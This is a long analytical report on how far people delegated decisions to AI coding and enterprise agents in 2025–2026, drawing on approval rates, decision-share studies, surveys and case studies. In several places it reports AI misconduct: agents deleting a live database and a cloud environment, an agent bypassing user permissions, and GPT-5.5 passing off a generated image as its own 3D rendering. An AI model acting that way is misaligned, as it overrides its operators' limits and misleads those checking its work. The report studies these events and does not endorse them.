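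Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manually approved sessions may have been riskier to begin with. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

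Under the definition used here, auto mode delegates approval as well as the work, at least for actions that take effect immediately. A person may still read the finished code before merging it, but by then a command may already have deleted something.

The change also makes auto-approval rates from different years hard to compare. In late 2025 users had to switch auto-approve on, so the 20% and 40% figures reflected their own choices, even if made for convenience. A much higher share after August 2026 would mostly reflect Anthropic's choice of default. A user's decision to return to manual approval is now more informative.

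Older figures for manual approval also need care, because even in 2025 some sessions without full auto-approve would have involved few permission requests. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of active terminal users had written standing rules that let shell commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic considers most of these rules about as permissive as allowing everything. They were spreading quickly, so they were probably less common in 2025.

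The approval rate for individual requests can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a user sees 1,000 requests under manual approval and refuses 30, an approval rate of 97%. In auto mode, the classifier handles 990 of them and the user sees only the ten most doubtful, of which she refuses five. Her approval rate drops to 50%, which makes her look far more vigilant, although she refuses a sixth as many actions as before.

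## Who makes the decisions when people work with coding agents

Running times and approval rates are weak evidence of who made the decisions. An agent can run for an hour on a plan that a person wrote, and a developer who approves every command may still have let the agent choose the plan. Anthropic's June 2026 study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, examined the decisions themselves in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, which some 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026.

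### Counting decisions

Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a classifier, read each session and listed the meaningful decisions in it. *Planning decisions* were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. *Execution decisions* were about how to do it, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. The classifier credited each decision to the user or to Claude, and these credits gave the user's share of each type of decision in every session.

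On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This is slightly oversimplified, since Claude also made about 30% of the decisions about what to build.

The number of actions Claude took per prompt, a separate measure that didn't depend on the classifier's list, fit these results. The average was about ten. It was about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. But users with more expertise in the task also got more actions per prompt, about 12 for experts and five for novices. A long chain of actions can mean that the user left the planning to Claude, or that the user knew the subject well enough to write instructions that gave Claude a lot to do.

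### One session, decision by decision

The online shop with the wrong refunds shows how the count works. Its developer tells Claude that customers who used a discount code should get back what they paid. She also tells it to use the shop's existing money library and leave past orders alone. Claude reads the code and offers either to recalculate the discount at the time of the refund or to look up the amount the customer paid. She picks the second. Claude edits two files, writes two tests, runs them with the old ones and reports that the work is complete.

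| Decision | Kind | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the refunds | Planning | User |
| Leave past orders alone | Planning | User |
| Look up the amount paid | Planning | User |
| Stop when the old tests and two new ones pass | Planning | Claude |
| Use the existing money library | Execution | User |
| Which two files to edit | Execution | Claude |
| How to write the calculation | Execution | Claude |
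| Round fractions of a penny down | Execution | Claude |
| Which test commands to run | Execution | Claude |

The developer made three of the four planning decisions (75%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%), which is close to Anthropic's averages.

The third row is debatable because Claude thought of both options and she only chose between them. If a classifier credited whoever proposed the idea, her planning share would be 50%. This problem is common because many developers now have the agent draft a plan first. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, describes tools that split planning into a specification, a technical plan and a task list, with the developer reviewing each document before the next one is generated. Someone who approves a twelve-point plan may have decided on each point or only on the plan as a whole. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans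 they saw, so approval was often a real choice, but that rate doesn't show how many points they considered in each plan.

The method also gives every decision the same weight. If *u* is 1 for a decision the user made and 0 for one Claude made, and *w* is the decision's importance, then the user's weighted share is

Σ(*w* × *u*) ÷ Σ*w*

With equal weights, the developer's planning share is 75%. If the decision about when to stop is weighted five times as heavily as each of the others, because two weak tests could let wrong refunds through, her share drops to 3 ÷ 8, or 38%. If the goal is weighted five times as heavily instead, her share rises to 7 ÷ 8, or 88%. Weighting could move the published 70% a long way in either direction. Execution decisions are not always minor either. Rounding a million refunds down by a penny each would cost customers £10,000, but that decision counts the same as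 the choice of test command.

### Decisions that nobody discussed

The new code determines whether delivery charges are refunded, although neither the developer nor Claude mentioned them. A classifier that looks for decisions in the transcript could easily miss this one. Claude presumably sets most such defaults, so leaving them out makes users look more in control than they were. Counting this decision would lower the developer's share of planning decisions from 75% to 60%.

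In their public collection of coding sessions, Baumann and colleagues identified "vague requesters", who describe tasks loosely and leave decisions to the agent. "Expert nitpickers", who keep to one goal and correct the agent's work in detail, were more common. They were the largest group even in "vibe coding" sessions, at 36.7%.

Anthropic's average also gives a two-minute fix the same weight as a day's work. Suppose a user made both planning decisions in each of nine short sessions, but only eight of the 40 in one long session. The user's average share per session would be 92%, but the user would have made only 26 of the 58 decisions, or 45%. If people delegated more of the planning in long sessions, the 70% figure would overstate their share of all planning decisions.

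The classifiers' work is hard to check. Anthropic says the sessions can be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a standard, so it compared its classifiers with a stronger model, which agreed with them on most sessions. But the models could share a bias, such as crediting the user with any idea she accepted.

The study also left out software that calls Claude Code automatically, one-off commands that run without a conversation, and use through other companies' code editors. The 70% figure therefore covers only people who were present and typing.

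The gap between 70% and 20% is wide enough that most of these problems probably wouldn't erase it. The exact figures are less certain, and they don't describe 2025 alone, because only three of the seven months fell in that year and the main text of the study gives a single average for the whole period. That average could be 70% even if users' share of planning decisions fell from 80% in October to 60% in April.

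The work changed over those months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software (including deploying it and monitoring live systems) rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. Mistakes in live systems can take effect at once, so Claude's execution decisions may have come to matter more, even if its share of them stayed the same.

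### What Anthropic's engineers handed over

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) gives better evidence about 2025 itself. In August, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, and it published the results in December. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work to it. Someone with average use who could fully delegate 20% would have used Claude for another 39% of their work that still needed a person's attention, or about two thirds of the work they used it for.

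Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* didn't define "fully delegate". Anthropic notes that some people may have taken it to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only light oversight. The survey also asked what people *could* delegate, which may differ from what they did delegate. An engineer might keep a task he enjoys even though Claude could do it alone, or might be in a hurry and merge code he knows he should have read.

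The survey wasn't anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that its employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. This bias would have raised the delegation figure, which makes the low result more believable, although engineers who wanted to seem careful may have understated how much they delegate.

The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* covers a later survey of about 9,700 Claude users. About 33% thought AI could handle 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60 to 90%, and around 4% said it could do their entire job. The headline overstates this result, because the groups add up to half of users only if those who said as little as 30% are counted. Work that AI can "handle" may also still need checking, so although this survey seems to show much more delegation than the earlier one, the two can't establish how much delegation grew.

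In the interviews, Anthropic's engineers said they handed over work that was easy to check, self-contained, repetitive or unimportant, such as code for a quick experiment. They also delegated simple tasks in areas they knew little about. They usually did a job themselves if it would take less than ten minutes, or if explaining their team's code to Claude would take longer than the work. They kept high-level design for themselves, along with anything that depended on "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. This matches the later finding that users made most of the planning decisions. Several engineers expected this division of work to change as models improved.

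Most of these criteria are sensible because they keep errors minor or easy to find. Delegating unfamiliar work is riskier, since an engineer who doesn't know Linux well is less likely to notice when Claude gets it wrong. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which someone with less experience might have accepted. Another engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only on unfamiliar routes but now followed on their daily commute, trusting that it had considered all the options. The comparison suggests that this engineer still set the goal but had largely stopped checking how Claude reached it.

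People may also delegate out of habit more than these reasons suggest. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). The autonomy they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. The sample wasn't meant to be representative, and an activity such as testing can include both trivial and critical work. Still, if this was also true in 2025, an average like 70% combines people who plan nearly everything with others who plan much less.

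Anthropic also compared 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from its own staff, drawn from February and August 2025. The longest run of consecutive tool calls in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Code design and planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9% of use, so engineers were bringing Claude into the kind of work they said they kept for themselves. They may only have wanted a second opinion, and Claude Code was first released publicly in February, when even staff had little experience with it. But if people were starting to give up planning decisions, an increase like this would be one of the first signs.

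### What developers did with AI's output

METR's trial recorded both what developers did with AI's output and what they said about it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random, with even odds, whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

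The trial is best known for finding that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, although afterwards the developers believed AI had cut the time by 20%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations in Cursor. After rejecting one, they tried another prompt or gave up. Judged by how often they overruled the AI, which is Aghion and Tirole's measure, these developers kept a great deal of real authority. One said that using AI wouldn't change his approach to a task, because the AI "was much more suggestable than I was".

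In Becker and colleagues' trial, 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. The developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, so the acceptance rate, which comes from Cursor's records, is stronger evidence than these self-reports. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, which would be about 11 minutes of an average two-hour task.

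The acceptance rate could have been low even if the developers weren't especially vigilant. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the AI often lacked unwritten knowledge that the developers had. The developers were also unusually well placed to spot mistakes. A beginner building a website with the same tools might have accepted nearly everything.

Even a developer who reads every line of code may not check the commands the agent runs. In the 2026 survey, Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review.

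METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits (METR, 2026). Both estimates are consistent with no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI.

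This shows that developers had come to depend on AI, which is different from giving it authority. But some participants did unrelated work while the agent ran, and some ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably time them. These participants can't have been watching every step. METR's update doesn't repeat the first trial's measures of acceptance and review, so the close checking in that trial may not have lasted through the year.

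### How large the requested tasks were

*The Shift to Agentic AI* provides a baseline for the end of 2025 from OpenAI's Codex data. It uses a 0.1% sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their data. A model estimated how long each request would have taken an experienced person, and the paper reports the share of users who made at least one request in a month that was estimated to take longer than a given time.

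| Estimated human time for the largest request | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

In December 2025, nearly two thirds of these users didn't ask Codex to do any job of an hour or more. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the estimates directional rather than exact.

The later growth is less dramatic than it looks, because a person who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one big one. If a fraction *p* of requests exceed an hour and everyone sends *n* of them a month, the share of users who cross the threshold is

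1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* stays at 2%, an increase from 22 requests to 60 would raise the share from 36% to 70%, with no change in the typical request. The same increase would raise the eight-hour share from 2.1% to only about 6%, far short of 25.6%. So unless use grew much more than this, people started requesting bigger jobs in 2026.

The size of a job is a poor measure of the authority it carries. Converting a large program to a newer version of its programming language could take a person a week, but the old program already determines what the new one should do. Choosing which customers to refuse credit might take an afternoon but involve far more important decisions. The Codex data also suggest that people set the direction early. In May 2026, the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of work, and users tended to follow it with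 narrower refinements.

Agents were a small part of most people's AI use for much of 2025, even at OpenAI, which made Codex. OpenAI reports that through August, its average worker used less than 10% of their *tokens* (the units of text that a model processes) on Codex. By October, OpenAI said nearly all its engineers used Codex, but the average engineer did not move most of their AI use to it until December. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, which Wu and colleagues cite, 31% of developers said they used AI agents.

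### Important tasks and work that AI led

A study by outside researchers, including groups at Stanford and Oxford, appears to contradict the idea that people kept the important decisions. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of about 250,000 Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. The researchers saw only aggregated data. Anthropic says it could review their work for privacy, misuse risks, confidential information and accuracy but had no other say in the content.

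This study is good evidence that people gave AI more than trivial work, at least by 2026. But people can delegate a consequential task and still make the consequential decisions themselves. A lawyer who asks Claude to draft a contract has delegated an important task, but she still decides whether her client should sign it. If she sends the draft without reading it, she has also delegated the choice of terms. This study and the 70% planning share could both be right if people mostly delegated the execution of important work.

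In September 2026, Reuters reported an estimate that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This estimate is more relevant to who was in charge.

Anthropic gave no figure for 2025, but the share of research led by Claude was presumably no higher then, since the models were weaker and the share was rising steeply. Claude would therefore have led almost none of the research at a company where, even by Greenblatt's cautious estimate, it wrote about half the merged code. This is probably the clearest sign that writing much of the code in 2025 did not mean having much control.

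Claude could have influenced many projects even when the share of work it led was under 1%. If it made three of every ten planning decisions on every project, it would lead none of them by most definitions. The jump to 26% could also exaggerate how quickly Claude's role grew. If Anthropic's models classified each piece of work as either led by Claude or not, an increase in Claude's part from 45% to 55% would have been enough to change a project's classification.

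People may also have kept making most of the decisions in 2025 for reasons other than Claude's ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article describes success both as picking a better step and as matching the human's judgement, so 51% could mean that Claude was about as good as the researchers or only that it agreed with them about half the time. If Claude was about as good, people were still making most of these choices out of caution or habit, which could change much faster than a model's abilities.

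## What surveys and field studies found about enterprise agents

Most of the evidence on who made the decisions comes from software, where agents spread first and left detailed records. For other kinds of business, the evidence comes mainly from surveys. Different surveys put AI adoption in 2025 at 18%, 41%, 78% and 88%. All four figures could be right, because they are shares of different things.

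### Why the adoption surveys disagree

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023. At first it asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Appel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that 3.7% of firms said yes in autumn 2023 and 9.7% in August 2025.

In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead, and by the end of the year the rate was about 18%, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares several surveys. A furniture maker whose bookkeeper drafts emails with a chatbot could truthfully have answered no in August and yes in December. Reported use was 159% higher under the new question in manufacturing, but only 47% higher in professional services, where writing and analysis are often the product.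 Most of the apparent rise from 9.7% to 18% therefore probably came from the wording.

Other surveys asked different people. The highest figure comes from a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reported in *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025).

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December | Firms of all sizes | AI in any business function | 18% of firms |
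| Real-Time Population Survey, November | Individuals | Generative AI for their own job | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November | Executives | Any of seven technologies | 78% of workers are at firms that use it |
| McKinsey, June and July | People at all levels of organisations | Regular use in at least one function | 88% of respondents |

Allen thinks the survey results differ mainly because the surveys cover different firms and count them differently. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers, and these larger firms use AI more. The executives' survey weights each firm by its headcount, so if a bank with 50,000 employees uses AI in one office, all 50,000 are counted.

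However, weighting by headcount seems to explain only a small part of the gap. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, applied it to the Bureau's survey, the rate rose from 18% to 32%, closing 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census figure and the executives' 78%. The executives' figure is also higher because it counted robotics and older kinds of machine learning. For text generation with language models alone, it was 54%.

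Some of the rest may come from executives, who, as Allen points out, may feel pressure to say their firms use AI. Usage logs give some reason to be careful with what leaders report. Many surveys have found that executives use AI more than their staff do, but OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) found the opposite in its customers' logs. Six months after a company adopted ChatGPT, early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than executives.

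None of these questions distinguishes agents from chatbots. The Census Bureau's original wording listed voice recognition and "virtual agents" as examples of AI, so a telephone menu that understands speech would have counted as AI. The questions also don't measure how much a firm relies on the technology. Of the 41% of workers who used generative AI for their jobs, fewer than a third had used it daily in the previous week.

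### How many firms were scaling agents

McKinsey asked about agents, which it defined as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that can act in the real world, planning and carrying out several steps of a workflow. Of its 1,993 participants, 23% said their organisation was scaling an agentic system somewhere, and another 39% said it had begun experimenting with agents. Singla and colleagues list the combined 62% among their key findings.

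The 62% figure is weak evidence about delegation. McKinsey defines experimenting with AI as "any use or early testing", which might include one team trying an agent for an afternoon. Scaling means expanding use within at least one business function, and most of the organisations that were scaling agents did so in only one or two. No more than 10% of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function. According to McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*, the highest rate for any combination of industry and function was 24%, for software engineering at technology companies. A company that extends a coding agent from two teams to six is scaling agents by this definition, even if a person reads every line of the agent's code before it is merged.

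McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits from a finding that most companies are interested but stuck in pilots. Its respondents also answered for their whole organisations, and a junior employee of a large one may not know what other departments use. The reported rise in AI use from 20% of organisations in 2017 to 88% in 2025 is even weaker evidence, because McKinsey changed its definition of use several times. In 2017 a company had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale, but by 2025 regular use in one function was enough.

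Companies that sell AI have a more direct interest in large numbers. OpenAI claimed more than one million business customers in *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). A dentist with one chat subscription and an insurer that processes claims through the API could each count as one customer. Anthropic's 77% automation figure is a share of use, not of customers.

### What builders said about their agents

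*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed account of enterprise agents that year, surveyed 306 practitioners who built them and interviewed 20 teams between April and November. Its main analysis covers the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. About half of these agents served their company's employees, and 40% served outside customers. Most builders wanted to raise productivity, and only 12% named reducing risk as a reason.

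The study's abstract reports that 68% of the agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and that 74% depended primarily on human evaluation. Both figures come from far fewer than 86 systems, because every question was optional. Sixty builders answered the question about steps and 31 the one about evaluation, so the percentages represent about 41 and 23 systems. If these builders were a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* answers would be roughly

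1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

which is 12 percentage points for the first figure and 15 for the second. The true shares could then be as low as 56% and 59%. The builders were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The data also don't support the word "primarily". Builders could select several evaluation methods, and 74% selected human evaluation, 52% a second AI model as judge, and 42% fixed rules. Human evaluation can include experts who validated answers while the team was still developing the agent, so the 74% figure doesn't establish that a person checked each result before it took effect.

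The figure for steps is better evidence of control, because it concerns what happens while the agent runs. Ten steps is also close to the roughly ten actions Claude Code took per prompt in Anthropic's data. But the number of steps, like running time, has little to do with the stakes, since an agent can send a payment in one step.

### Why builders limited autonomy

Reliability was the most common reason. Among the builders who ranked their difficulties, 38% put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, speed and scale. Long runs make reliability harder because mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and mistakes are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability

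*r*ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has an 82% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake and a 36% chance of completing fifty. If a person finds and corrects any mistakes after ten steps, the agent can start the next ten from a sound position. Real mistakes aren't independent, and a good agent notices some of its own, but a builder might still choose short runs, even with a capable model, because the chance of a mistake grows with each step.

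Builders also limited what the agent could plan. In 16 of the 20 case studies, they set the sequence of tasks in advance, and the agent worked within each task. Claude Code's users made most of the planning decisions session by session, whereas these builders made them once, for all future cases. This gives the business tight control over routine cases. Unusual cases are more of a problem because nobody designed the workflow with them in mind.

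Mistakes in business work can also take a long time to surface. When a coding agent's output fails to compile or pass tests, the failure appears in minutes. But a team that built an AI agent for insurance work told Pan and colleagues that they learned of errors only through their consequences, such as lost money or a delay in a patient's approval.

Many teams therefore limited the harm an error could do. Six gave their agents read-only access. Three kept agents in isolated or simulated environments. Another let its agent reach live systems only through an intermediate layer that hid the systems' internal details. One team gave each agent the same permissions as its user, but found that the agent could bypass those permissions where tools and documents had conflicting settings.

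Prototypes and research systems were more likely than deployed agents to run for tens of steps or with no set limit. Pan and colleagues interpret this to mean that builders reduce autonomy when they deploy. But they compared different systems rather than following the same ones from prototype to production, so perhaps the agents that got deployed were the ones that already had tight limits.

### Who decided what in three deployments

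Three of the case studies show how differently the work could be divided.

| Agent | What the agent decided | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance approvals | Its findings on coverage, medical necessity and risk | The stages and their order, and what to do with the findings |
| Incident diagnosis | The likely fault and a plan to repair it | Whether to carry out the plan |
| Code migration | How to explore and change the code | The goal and the tests a change had to pass |

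The insurance agent helped clinicians prepare approval requests to insurers. It always looked up the patient's coverage first, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. A second model scored its confidence in each answer. Experts received the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the others, so some high-confidence answers went ahead without expert review.

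Nurses used the results, and the study describes people in such systems as the final decision-makers or verifiers. Whether this was task assistance depends on whether nurses compare the agent's findings with patients' records or, when they have many requests to file, forward them without checking. The interviews were with engineers, who know where nurses fit in the workflow but can't say how carefully they read the findings.

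In the second case, an agent diagnosed failures in a company's live systems and wrote reports for the engineers on duty. It had read-only access, so it couldn't carry out the plans it proposed. An engineer who always follows those plans has given up real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but the engineer still has to act before anything changes and can stop halfway.

The code migration agent, which moved programs to a newer version of the data-processing software Spark, had the most freedom. It was the only one of the 20 that could explore without a set workflow. It worked in a copy of the company's systems, and its changes were merged after software had verified them. Of the three, it came closest to delegation. Delegation was also easiest to justify here, because tests could compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's. The builders gave the most freedom to the agent whose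 work least needed human judgement, which is consistent with Tomašev and colleagues' account of verifiable work.

### Who was likely to answer

Pan and colleagues distributed the survey at a Berkeley summit on agents, at a meetup for people with agents in production, through an online course and on social media. They recruited interviewees through professional networks and technical events. Most of the case-study teams were in the Americas, with a few in Europe. The researchers describe the study as a record of the leading edge and do not claim that it covers agent development everywhere.

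If even the most advanced firms limited agents to ten steps, ordinary firms probably gave them less freedom. But the sample may have missed the most reckless deployments. A company that let an agent approve loans unsupervised would have had little reason to let researchers interview its engineers, and some companies prohibited interviews. People who attend technical events on agents may also know more about safe design than the staff of a small firm that connects a ready-made agent to its customer inbox.

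Builders can report reliably on the limits they set, but not on what users do within them. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command even though the software had stopped and asked them. Pan and colleagues would have recorded that product as having frequent human intervention. The 68% figure is therefore good evidence that builders of enterprise agents planned for people to stay in control, but much weaker evidence that those people exercised that control.

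### What agents could do unaided

Builders had good reason to be cautious if agents left alone would mostly have failed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 240 real freelance projects, including product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data dashboards. Professionals had spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project and charged about $630. Each agent received the client's brief and input files and had to deliver finished work with no further help. Three evaluators then compared its work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

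The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Nearly half of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, over a third were incomplete, and 18% included corrupted or empty files. One failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The agents did better at editing audio, making logos and writing code for interactive charts.

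The 2.5% figure probably understates what the models of the time could do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first tests gave agents only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The index is also limited to work that evaluators can inspect on a screen, so much of it is design, video and 3D modelling, where language models were weak. It leaves out projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team.

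AI scores varied widely between tests. In February 2026 the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of shorter office tasks that mostly involve research and writing, the best model matched or beat professionals 74% of the time. The typical enterprise agent did work more like GDPval's, so poor results on the Remote Labor Index's animation tasks don't explain why an insurer kept nurses involved.

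Scores on the Remote Labor Index then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026. Part of that increase came from a better test set-up, which gave agents up to 24 hours and had a second agent criticise the work before delivery. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November, about twice the next-highest score in its comparison.

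A higher success rate makes it more worthwhile to let an agent try first, but it doesn't remove the need to check. Suppose a client gives every project to an agent, spends *c* hours checking the result and hires a professional for *H* hours whenever it fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average time saved per project is

*pH* − *c*

The index's evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to check a project. With *H* = 28.9 hours, a client who spends that long checking saves about half an hour per project at the 2025 success rate and 11.7 hours at the 2026 rate. A real client would take longer to check because they would have no professional version to compare with. Without any check, 59 of every 100 projects would be unacceptable in 2026, and the client wouldn't know which ones. For work of this kind, better agents made the case for task assistance much stronger but had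 not yet made unchecked delegation sensible.

AI judges didn't check agents' work well either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from its own crude 3D model. A judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right program to notice. Many builders of enterprise agents also used AI judges, but all the interviewed teams that did so kept some human review.

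### How far the 2025 picture has aged

The share of American firms using AI has grown slowly since the end of 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it between 17% and 20% from December to early May. It was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. The remaining firms, nearly four in five, said they didn't use AI in any part of the business or didn't know.

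Large companies expanded their use of agents faster than smaller ones. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,719 people in May and June, 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said their organisations were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

OpenAI's customer data show the largest change. *Enterprise signals* reports that in June 2026 Codex produced 64% of the text, measured in tokens, that enterprise customers received from Codex and ChatGPT. OpenAI takes this as a sign of "more substantive, delegated work". But the company acknowledges that agents produce far more text per task than chatbots do. If an agent's task takes 20 times as many tokens as a chat request, agents could produce 64% of the tokens while handling about 8% of the requests.

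Agents also spread beyond programmers. Between February and the summer, the number of weekly Codex users at enterprise customers grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, compared with fivefold in engineering. OpenAI doesn't give the starting numbers, so the larger multiples may reflect small starting numbers. The growth still matters because lawyers and recruiters have no equivalent of a test suite, and an error in a contract may stay hidden until somebody relies on the clause. OpenAI's example of the new work is an agent that gathers information and drafts a presentation for a person to review.

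Much of the growth was at a small group of companies. The top tenth of OpenAI's enterprise customers by usage generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical customers in January, and 8.3 times as many in June. Typical customers' use had grown only two- to threefold in a year, and OpenAI suggests many of them still rely on simple chat assistants. The 2025 picture of shallow deployment remains roughly accurate for typical customers but is out of date for the top tenth, at least as a description of how much work agents do. Token counts don't measure how many steps those agents take before a person intervenes, and Pan and colleagues' figures on that are from 2025.

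## Consequential decisions that AI did make in 2025

Adoption rates, token counts and shares of code measure how much work AI did, but seldom how much depended on that work. Individual cases show more directly whether people handed over consequential decisions. This section includes events that happened in 2025 and affected people, money or critical systems, if court papers, official statements or news reports established what the AI chose and what review took place.

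Five cases pass, some of them narrowly.

| Case | Who set the goal | What the AI chose | Who checked first | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities grants, April | Two government officials | Which grants related to diversity, and why | The agency's head, whom the officials overruled | A year of litigation |
| Veterans' contracts, from March | Government officials | Which contracts looked inessential | Agency staff, by the agency's account | High once a service stops |
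| Immigration recruits, autumn | The immigration agency | Which recruits had police experience | Apparently nobody | Extra training |
| Replit database, July | Nobody | To delete a live database | Nobody | Small |
| Amazon cloud system, December | Amazon's engineers | To delete and rebuild an environment | Apparently nobody | A 13-hour interruption |

These cases became public through a lawsuit, a leaked program, anonymous sources and one user's angry posts. They show that AI made such decisions but not how often, because an organisation usually has no reason to announce a bad decision made by its AI.

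### The humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research in subjects such as history and literature. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge McMahon (2026) ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional and that the officials responsible had no legal authority to make them.

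Those officials were Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Neither had worked in government or had a background in the humanities. The president had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and the endowment's staff had already rated its recent grants for their connection to DEI. Fox took the grants that staff had marked "not applicable" and gave ChatGPT a short description of each. He asked whether the grant related "at all to DEI" and requested a yes or no with an explanation, in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

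Fox set the goal and wrote the question, but he left ChatGPT to decide what the policy covered, and it interpreted the policy very broadly. It answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, and ended its explanation with "#DEI". It also answered yes for a project to digitise old books with movable flaps, because it said this promoted inclusivity in digitisation. McMahon thinks ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants. The words "at all" could also explain much of this broad interpretation, since almost any project about people has some connection to diversity.

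The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) gives enough figures to estimate how much these answers mattered. Fox asked ChatGPT about 1,162 grants. His final list marked 1,057 grants as DEI, some because of ChatGPT's answers and the rest because of the staff's ratings. Neither ChatGPT nor the staff flagged about 400 other grants. ChatGPT must therefore have answered yes for roughly 760 of the 1,162.

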